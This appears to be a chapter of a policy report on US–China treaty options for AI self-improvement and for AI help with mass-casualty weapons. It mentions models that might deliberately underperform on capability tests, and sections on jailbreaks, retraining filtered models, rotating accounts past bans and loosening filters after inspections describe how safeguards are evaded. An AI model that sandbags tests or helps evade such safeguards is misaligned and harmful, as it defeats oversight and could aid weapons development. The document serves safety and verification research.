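An illicit copy of a model runs on a machine where it shouldn't be, so investigators can look for it. An improved model is much harder to object to, since every AI company is trying to make one. In 2024, the scientists in Beijing wrote that no AI system should be able to improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". They could assume then that people did nearly all the work of building AI. Agents now do much of that work, so a treaty would have to specify how much they may do and who must approve it.

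### What became of "assistance"

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff until June. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system or pause it.

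In a second instalment in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

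The Beijing rule requires human "assistance" in AI self-improvement. OpenAI breaks the rule every day if this means people must do a real part of every task, but nobody breaks it if any human contribution is enough, because someone always sets a goal and pays for the chips. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, quote the rule without "assistance" and as a ban on self-improvement rather than on the ability to self-improve. Their version is more workable, but it still doesn't define what counts as approval.

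The word "improve" is loose too. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count using AI to select or create training data for the next model as a form of recursive improvement, and think this is plausibly happening already. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking an ordinary commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could. It trained a small, poor one without further help, and made it somewhat better when he asked. A treaty that simply forbade AI from training AI would prohibit his experiment.

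### One company under five rules

Suppose a company's AI agents design and launch 2,000 training runs a week, most of them small experiments, and add the successful changes to the next model. Every Friday a manager reads a three-page summary and signs it. Negotiators could use at least five rules to decide whether this is allowed.

| Rule | Does the company break it? | An easy way round it |
|---|---|---|
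| A person decides before each training run | Yes | Sign on Monday for the week ahead |
| AI does no more than a set share of the research | It depends on the unit | Choose a unit that makes the human share look large |
| Measured feedback from AI to AI research stays below a limit | Nobody could tell from one week's work | Choose the analysis that gives the lowest figure |
| Automated experiments use no more than a set amount of computing | It depends on how many chips the agents use | Have a person press the start button |
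| A state or joint body has licensed the research | It depends on the licence | Apply to a sympathetic government |

Requiring a decision before each run would rule out the Friday signature, which comes too late. But a manager who did nothing else in a 40-hour week would have only 72 seconds for each run, so the rule would have to cover only runs above a certain size. Choosing that compute threshold would be difficult, and agents could go on testing ideas in smaller runs. The manager might then have to decide on a single large run that combined hundreds of changes nobody had examined.

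Inspectors could compare the time of each approval with the sealed computing records to check whether the manager signed before the run began. It would be harder to tell whether the manager had thought about the proposal. Conitzer compares the problem to that of a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, a manager will find it even harder to resist an AI that argues well for its own proposal. Inspectors could covertly insert proposals that plainly broke the company's safety rules and count how many the manager stopped.

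A limit on AI's share of the research must specify how that share is measured. In August, OpenAI's agents put in about 76% of the working hours (3.1 out of every 4.1). In October, they completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. A 50% limit would forbid OpenAI's research if inspectors counted hours and allow it if they counted those tasks. OpenAI also expects the work hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, so they could stay fully occupied while the automated part of the research grew tenfold.

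Surveying staff wouldn't settle the matter. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of how employees used its models provided little evidence about the level of risk. This was partly because of the sample and the wording, but METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### A reproduction number for research

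A limit on feedback would come closest to what people fear, which is AI that speeds up the making of better AI, which speeds it up again. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a measure of this that works much like the reproduction number of a disease:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research if none of the gain is lost. A fraction χ of that gain survives testing, review and training and reaches the next model. The hardening rate σ is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult.

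Suppose that one step in capability raises research productivity by 20%, that half of this gain is realized, and that each step makes further progress 8% harder. Then R, the ratio of the realized gain to the added difficulty, is 0.5 × 20 ÷ 8 = 1.25. The effects of a small improvement grow over successive generations of models when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. R may fall back below 1 as the remaining ideas become harder to find.

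R also doesn't measure how fast AI is advancing. In Burtsev's simplest model, a company that buys more chips speeds up its progress without changing R. Feedback can also start slowly when R is above 1. If R is 1.25 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better research model, the effect of a small gain takes at least 19 months to double. A government watching only the pace of new releases might miss this feedback.

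The formula helps to explain when a human signature matters. A manager who signs every summary and rejects nothing does not change χ. Making the agents wait a week for the signature would slow the amplification slightly, but R would still be 1.25. If reviewers rejected enough of the agents' work to lower χ from 0.5 to 0.4, R would fall to 1.

The most awkward result for rival states is that each could honestly keep to a limit on R while their joint R exceeds it. Improvements spread through published papers, shared software and downloadable models, so each developer's gains also help the others. Suppose that American and Chinese developers each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and that each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Their joint R is then 1.1, although both countries are within a limit of 1.

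### Could an outsider measure it?

Nobody has yet measured R for a real company. Doing so would require estimating, over successive generations of models, how strongly each improvement fed back into research and how much harder progress had become. Burtsev notes that existing benchmarks do not isolate the effect of better AI on later AI development.

The closest attempt is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, which measured how much faster the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about fifteen interviews. According to a METR statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the material they saw included training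 metrics, the computing power used in each area of training, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

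Anthropic's own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress is met when capabilities advance, or the company expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

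In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed it. All these people were discussing one company, with its cooperation. American and Chinese officials would have a stronger motive to choose the analysis that suited them, and a limit of 2 would give them many to choose from.

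A limit on overall progress can also hide how far automation has gone. Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled overall progress, software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast, because it is only one source of that progress. In a simple model like Tadepalli's, that requires four to nine times as much research labour. Because researchers have since used up some of the easier ideas, Cotra's very uncertain guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. A treaty that let AI double overall progress might sound modest but permit almost complete automation of researchers' daily work.

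METR's work is good evidence that a friendly outsider with months of access can detect a large acceleration. But a rival would get much less access, and even a precise figure for acceleration would not show whether R was above 1.

### Rationing the experiments

Inspectors can count computing power more reliably than they can measure feedback. An agreement could let agents run experiments on, say, no more than 5% of a company's research chips. But a chip does the same work whether a person or an agent started the job. If the company from the earlier example hired ten people to press a start button 200 times a week each, its 2,000 automated experiments would officially count as started by humans.

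Developers also move computing to wherever the rules are loosest. In the week after OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models in August, computing for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Computing for reinforcement learning on other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that drop.

Both problems disappear if the limit covers all research computing, like the limits on total computing discussed earlier. In Burtsev's simplest model, such a limit would slow progress without pushing R below 1. It might do more in practice, because a company with too few chips to test its agents' ideas can't build those ideas into the next AI model, which lowers χ.

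### What 25 researchers thought of red lines

Field and colleagues conducted their interviews in August and September 2025, when agents did much less of this work. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea.

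One participant, a forecasting researcher, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. This holds for the five rules. Inspectors can easily check the time of a signature, but they learn little from it about runaway improvement. R describes the danger far better, but nobody can measure it yet. An employee of a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". Another thought that AI might reach a threshold set today without much happening, in which case a ban would have held back useful progress for nothing.

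Almost all of the 25 participants favoured some form of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. OpenAI now says that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. Transparency is easier to agree on than a prohibition. But 17 of the participants also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the strongest research systems for their own use, which would leave outsiders with little to check the reports against.

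The sample was small and not random, and some participants were recruited through personal contacts. The study is therefore better evidence of what objections researchers would raise to a red line than of how many researchers hold them.

### Starting when a rival might start

Conitzer's contribution is a game about whether to set off self-improvement when someone else faces the same choice. Each side gains 1 from starting its own process and nothing from the other's. Each process also does expected damage *r* to both sides. If the risks add up, two processes do twice the damage. They may not add up, because AI of this kind might either always escape control or never do so, in which case a second process would bring no new danger. The payoffs to one side are:

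| | Both start | Only this side starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, r = 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = 3/2 | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| Risks don't add up, r = 3/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

When r is 1/4, both sides start, and both are better off than if neither had. When r is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by starting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither started. This happens whenever risks add up and r is between 1/2 and 1, and an agreement then needs penalties. When risks add up and r is 3/2, starting is against each side's own interest, so no agreement is necessary.

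If the two states' risks don't add together and r is 3/2, the right choice depends on what the rival does. Neither side wants to start first, but once the rival has started, the damage will happen anyway and a state may as well collect the benefit. Conitzer calls this a stag hunt, another name for the trust dilemma described earlier. Holding back is the better choice when the chance that the rival is also holding back is greater than 1 ÷ r, which is 67% when r is 3/2 but only 20% when r is 5. Leaders who think self-improvement is very dangerous could therefore hold back on fairly weak evidence that the rival is doing the same.

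The two sides may disagree about r. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly doubt an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, and that Chinese companies just want to make money from AI. This is one person's impression, and Zheng Nanning's warning about self-improving AI suggests the opposite. But if Beijing put r at 1/4, it would start. Where risks are not additive, Washington would then start too, even if it thought the danger was enormous.

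Conitzer finds it odd that two sides would end up in the dangerous outcome when doing nothing is the natural default. His best explanation is habit, since companies have always pushed ahead with weaker AI and each expects the others to do the same with self-improvement. A clear red line could help by making self-improvement a definite choice rather than something companies drift into, so even a rather arbitrary definition of it would have some value if both governments recognised the same one.

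### Giving up the main source of advantage

A working off switch or a rule against uncontrolled copies takes little away from a country's AI industry, but a limit on automated research slows the work that produces every other advantage in AI. If American companies advanced at twice the old pace while Chinese companies stayed at the old pace, an eight-month American lead would grow to about 20 months within a year. If only one country obeyed the limit, it would fall behind in cyber defence and weapons design as well as in chatbots.

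A ban on AI-driven AI research might also block safety research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous agents, and companies would surely ask a treaty to exempt such work. The exemption would be easy to abuse, because the same agents and chips can do the banned research as well. Conitzer is sceptical of OpenAI's argument. He thinks that building a fully automated alignment researcher would be the last alignment work people ever did, and he doubts they would do it well while they understand the dangers so poorly.

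It therefore matters who may give permission. If a company's signature is enough, the manager's routine Friday sign-off would qualify once it moved to Monday. A licence from the company's own government would be a more serious check. But a government could license the project its rival most fears, such as a military laboratory where agents design successive models with hardly any human involvement. That project would be sanctioned, and the rival would be in as much danger as before.

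A joint licensing body would answer that objection by giving each state a say over the other's most valuable research. Its American and Chinese members would have to read each other's research plans before voting on them, and either side could stall the other's applications while its own companies caught up. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called it a global decision whether the whole field should slow down as self-improvement nears, but no global body has the authority to make that decision.

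The two governments could still make a narrower agreement. Each could promise that no laboratory in its country will start a large training run designed by AI agents until a named official has approved it, and let the other government check the approvals against computing records. Both have an interest in this because neither gains when a company in the other country automates its research without that country's government knowing. Limiting what the officials may approve, however, would require a cap on research computing, with penalties for exceeding it, and each side would then be bargaining over its lead.

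## Mass-casualty weapons: lacking the capability or refusing to use it

A government that keeps AI from helping terrorists gives up much less of its lead than one that slows AI research. A state could offer its rival two different assurances. It could claim that its model cannot help anyone build a mass-casualty weapon, however hard they try to get it to help (capability absence). Or it could admit that the model can help but claim that it will not, because the developer has trained it to refuse and filters its answers (behavioural refusal).

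### What both governments have already promised

In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members included trained chemists, killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway. The cult had also tried to make biological weapons and failed. The worry is that an AI model could supply the skills such a group lacks.

The United States and China already have legal duties to help keep these weapons from spreading. Both voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which was adopted unanimously in 2004 and forbids all states to support non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to outlaw such efforts and control related materials, which it defines to include technology. Both countries also belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans handing biological weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans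 helping "anyone" to make chemical weapons.

None of these texts mentions AI. Publishing a model openly hardly counts as "support" for a terrorist group, but a lawyer could argue that the model's weights are technology a state should control. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 relies mostly on states' own reports and has no inspectors. The two countries therefore share an aim under existing law, but that law has no rule about models.

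American officials have stated that aim. It was the purpose of the protocol Bessent spoke of in May, and President Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system. The Chinese government's AI safety framework lists the spread of weapons knowledge as a risk, but Chinese scholars have been more explicit. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian warns that small groups or even individuals could gain abilities once restricted to advanced state laboratories, and that neither country would benefit. Sun Chenghao includes AI's potential to help terrorist organisations among the problems no country can solve alone.

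### How developers make a model refuse

Developers have three main ways to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The first is safety training, which changes a finished model's weights by training it further on examples of declining dangerous requests. The second is to add filters, separate AI systems usually called classifiers, that read users' requests and the model's answers and block those that look dangerous. The third is to control who may use the model, for example by checking customers' identities and the work they do.

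Anthropic used all three when it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers passed requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older, weaker model, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because its new models could do real scientific work. It also began to keep all traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

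The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, show that such a refusal depends little on the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted, such as biomedical researchers. If Chinese officials asked whether "the model" would help a stranger with a dangerous experiment, the answer would depend on which product the stranger had.

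A thief who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos's, and would have no reason to install the classifiers. Safety training would still affect the stolen model's behaviour, but further training can remove its effects. The same is true of an open-weight model, whose users can leave out any filter its developer supplies.

Anthropic could not truthfully make the stronger claim that its model is unable to help. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, the company already treats several models, including Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 focused on whether it could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

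### The June order

The American government has taken a failed refusal seriously enough to restrict who can use AI models. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

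The reported cause was a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Amazon had found a way to make Fable search for software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen turned up only minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if models were always recalled over such narrow findings, nearly all new releases would stop. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable on 30 June, after working with Anthropic on a system for blocking jailbreaks. By then it had also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group.

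The dispute was about hacking, but a dispute about biology would be at least as hard to settle. An American company and its own government, with access to the same model, could not agree on whether a jailbreak was serious. If the United States promised China that its models refuse to help terrorists, the two governments would need to decide in advance which failures break the promise. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that treated every failure as a violation would put every developer in breach.

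### How long the safeguards hold

Testers pay most attention to universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of dangerous requests. AISI has found one in every system it has tested, but finding them is taking longer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the expert time needed for biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, between two models released six months apart. Davies, who leads AISI's red team, found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance, and credits the improvement to engineering effort. In May 2026 the team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

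Fable 5 did better. Outsiders competing for a reward spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. In July, the research group FAR.AI compared four leading models by estimating how much an attacker would spend to find an attack that worked on more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in a subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding one would cost less than $300 for each of two models. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack tried, and FAR.AI estimated that defeating them would cost more than $14,000.

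It is hard to tell from these results how well the safeguards would protect against terrorists. Davies' team is among the best in the world, so what took it seven hours might take an amateur weeks. But the FAR.AI prices are based on an attacker who puts in little effort, and an attacker can choose the weakest model on the market. If a promise covered only the best American developers, attackers could easily use another developer's model.

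Banning suspicious users also matters a great deal. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests, and each attempt is independent. Someone who rewords a request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer also notices and bans the user after 5% of the blocked attempts, the chance of getting an answer before a ban is only about 17%:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

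With four accounts, however, the same person again has about an even chance. Identity checks can therefore be as effective as a better classifier. But nobody can ban a person who runs an open-weight model at home, and Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A model that lacks the capability avoids these problems because a thief can't extract knowledge that isn't in the weights. Developers can try to produce such a model by removing the relevant text before training, or by unlearning, which means adjusting a trained model to suppress certain knowledge.

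Unlearning spares the developer from training the model again, but it usually hides knowledge more than it removes it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers could consistently undo earlier methods with a few hundred steps of further training. In their own tests, even training on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid a leading method of suppression. A company that downloaded such a model and adapted it for its own business could accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge.

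O'Brien and colleagues therefore tested the other approach. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtering worked as follows:

1. A simple program searched every document for terms associated with dangerous biology. About 92% of the documents passed at once.
2. A small AI classifier read the rest and decided which to remove.
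3. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the first step had flagged, about 8% of the total.

Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The researchers then tested the models on questions related to biological weapons but chosen to be harmless. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on subjects outside biology.

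The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. This is good evidence that filtering is harder to reverse than unlearning. But the models were small, the test questions were stand-ins for real weapons work, and a better attack might have succeeded sooner.

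### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a training run of ten thousand steps would cost about $50. Training a trillion-parameter model on the same text would take roughly 145 times as much computing, which would still cost only about $7,000.

Suitable text is much harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of 24,453 scientific documents that experts had assembled as part of a project costing more than $200,000. They think collecting high-quality material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. But if one person publishes the collection or a model retrained on it, other attackers no longer face this obstacle. The safeguard on an open-weight model therefore has to withstand the most capable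 person willing to share the result, who may not be a terrorist.

For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filters had removed. A developer that filters its data is left with rejected text that would be very useful to an attacker, which it has to guard or destroy.

Two studies from this autumn suggest different conclusions. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Biologists use these models to design drugs and study mutations. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave but had little effect on their predictions for other proteins. Larger models lost more performance and cost more to restore. But even the largest, with 3 billion parameters, recovered after at most 20 hours on one H100 chip, which costs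 about $80. That assumes the attacker has the missing sequences. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify publishing weights, and these results make that a weak justification for such models.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success by suppressing the unwanted knowledge throughout training as well as filtering it out, with medical knowledge as the test case. An attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to make a one-billion-parameter model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. This is a large gain if text is the attacker's main difficulty. The drawback is that the method can also make useful knowledge, such as medicine, hard to recover.

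### Documents and tools supplied later

A model trained without material on a subject may still be able to use a document about it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and their models, trained on filtered data, answered well when given the abstract with each question. Adding a method that scrambles the model's handling of dangerous topics prevented this, but no defence they tried worked against both retraining and supplied documents.

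Some argue that a model which has to look everything up is of limited help, because a person could search for the same documents. This is more convincing for a model that repeats what it reads than for a frontier agent, which can compare 50 papers, explain the parts a novice doesn't understand and suggest what to do when an experiment fails. An agent can also use specialised biological software that has abilities the agent lacks. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes AISI's test of whether coding agents can recreate such software when its makers have published only limited information. If agents can, withholding dangerous tools will protect people less.

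Very capable models may also work out some of what was filtered from their training data. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies. The company had not specifically trained it for this, yet Mythos-class models outperformed sophisticated models built for protein work. This suggests that removing only documents about weapons would leave a frontier model with much of the underlying skill. The result doesn't show that filtering would fail, because the Mythos-class models had presumably been trained on plenty of biology.

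### Checking the two claims

| | "Our model cannot help" | "Our model will not help" |
|---|---|---|
| What testers need | Questions, correct answers and text for retraining | Questions |
| Access they need | The weights, perhaps inside a computer both sides trust | An ordinary account |
| How the test could mislead them | The model does badly on purpose | The operator or model treats testers differently |
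| How long a pass stays valid | Until someone retrains the model or supplies what is missing | Until the operator changes a setting |

A low test score doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge of these weapons, because the model might have recognised the test and withheld correct answers. Retraining helps to distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge, which usually returns quickly. Testers could retrain the model on a little relevant text and compare its progress with that of a similar model that was certainly never trained on the subject. If the first model improved much faster, it probably had the knowledge before retraining.

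Testing an open-weight model after its release is too late, so an agreement would have to let the rival's testers examine it beforehand, in a facility that kept the weights from leaving.

Inspectors could also check the training data, but they would need to run a filter over all of it because a sample could easily miss dangerous documents. If a developer hid 24,453 of them among 400 million others, a random sample of 3,000 would include at least one only about 17% of the time. Filters need little enough compute to run on everything. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 H100s, so a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could filter a collection 30 times as large in less than four days. The sealed computing records would then have to show that the developer trained the model on that data and added nothing later.

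Refusal is much easier to sample. The research organisation SecureBio has a set of 542 biology questions, some of which a model should refuse and others it should answer. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 300 refusals out of 300 would suggest that a model answers no more than about 1% of similar questions. But that rate may soon change. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one model's refusal rate on the dangerous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80% within a month or so of early October, while another's had earlier risen from 46% to 74%. The changes came mostly from the filters around the models. An operator could tighten its filters before an inspection and loosen them afterwards without changing the model's weights. Testers would therefore need to send questions at unpredictable times, from accounts that looked like ordinary customers'.

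Both kinds of test use questions that are dangerous to share, because the questions suggest which steps weapons experts consider important. Tests of whether a model lacks the capability are worse, since marking them also requires knowing the right answers. A neutral data centre of the kind already proposed would keep the questions from the rival's officials, but each side would have to accept a score without seeing what the other had asked. Harmless stand-in questions avoid this problem but measure the danger less directly.

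### Medicine, biodefence and the state's own access

The same knowledge helps people to cure diseases and to spread them, so a model that lacks it or refuses to use it is less useful for medicine. Anthropic says its protein experts sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. A country that removed virology from all its models would lose some of that help in developing vaccines, perhaps when it needed them most. The Biological Weapons Convention protects the exchange of biological knowledge for peaceful purposes, and developing countries would have reason to complain if the most useful free models suddenly lost much of their information about infectious disease.

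Refusal can also make a model less useful, but the developer can adjust it. Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when Vals AI, a testing company, counted refusals as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. In August, Anthropic changed its classifiers to divert about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Restoring knowledge that had been filtered out of the model's training data would have been harder.

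Refusal also lets a state keep the full model for its own scientists. Both governments would probably insist on this, which is reasonable for a rule aimed at terrorists. But trusted people sometimes do terrible things. The FBI concluded that an employee of the US Army's own biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

A developer could combine the two approaches. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the public a filtered model and letting trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the dangerous sentences in the training data but putting a marker before each one. The developer then teaches the model to answer dangerous questions only when the marker is present. This might work well for a closed model, whose operator decides when to add the marker, but anyone who had the weights could presumably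 add it too.

### Two sample clauses

A refusal clause would suit models whose weights stay private:

*The operator of a covered model screens requests and answers for help with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. It relaxes the screening only for people whose identity and work it has checked. The other state may test the screening at any time through accounts that look like ordinary customers'. If its testers get answers to more than three quarters of an agreed set of questions with a single method, the operator blocks that method within 72 hours. Until it does, it sends all biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model.*

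The three-quarters figure comes from FAR.AI's definition and would have excluded a narrow failure like the one Anthropic described in June. The clause depends on the operator keeping the weights secure, so it should apply only if there is also a standard for weight security.

An absence clause would suit models that a developer wants to publish:

*Before a developer publishes the weights of a covered model, it removes agreed categories of text from the training data, and it destroys the removed text or guards it as closely as unpublished weights. Testers from both states then spend up to $1 million trying to restore the missing abilities, using any documents and tools they choose. The developer may publish the weights if the restored model gives a novice no more help than an agreed older model does.*

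The budget is about five times what it cost to produce the documents and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used. The comparison has to be with a fixed older model, because if it were with the best public model, one careless release would lower the standard for everyone.

China might find this easier to accept than a ban on open weights, since its companies could still publish models that write software and answer customers' questions as well as before. The American government has also encouraged open models, so the clause would bind companies in both countries. But on present evidence, a frontier model might fail the test whatever its developer removed, because no defence in *Deep Ignorance* held up when the model was both retrained and given documents. Chinese negotiators would then recognise that the clause amounted to a ban on publishing the strongest models.

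Better filtering would make that less likely, and it is one of the easier subjects for the two countries to collaborate on. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem that would benefit from collaboration. American and Chinese researchers could compare methods on harmless subjects, as Glarou and Jaggi did with medicine, and each side could keep its own list of what to remove.
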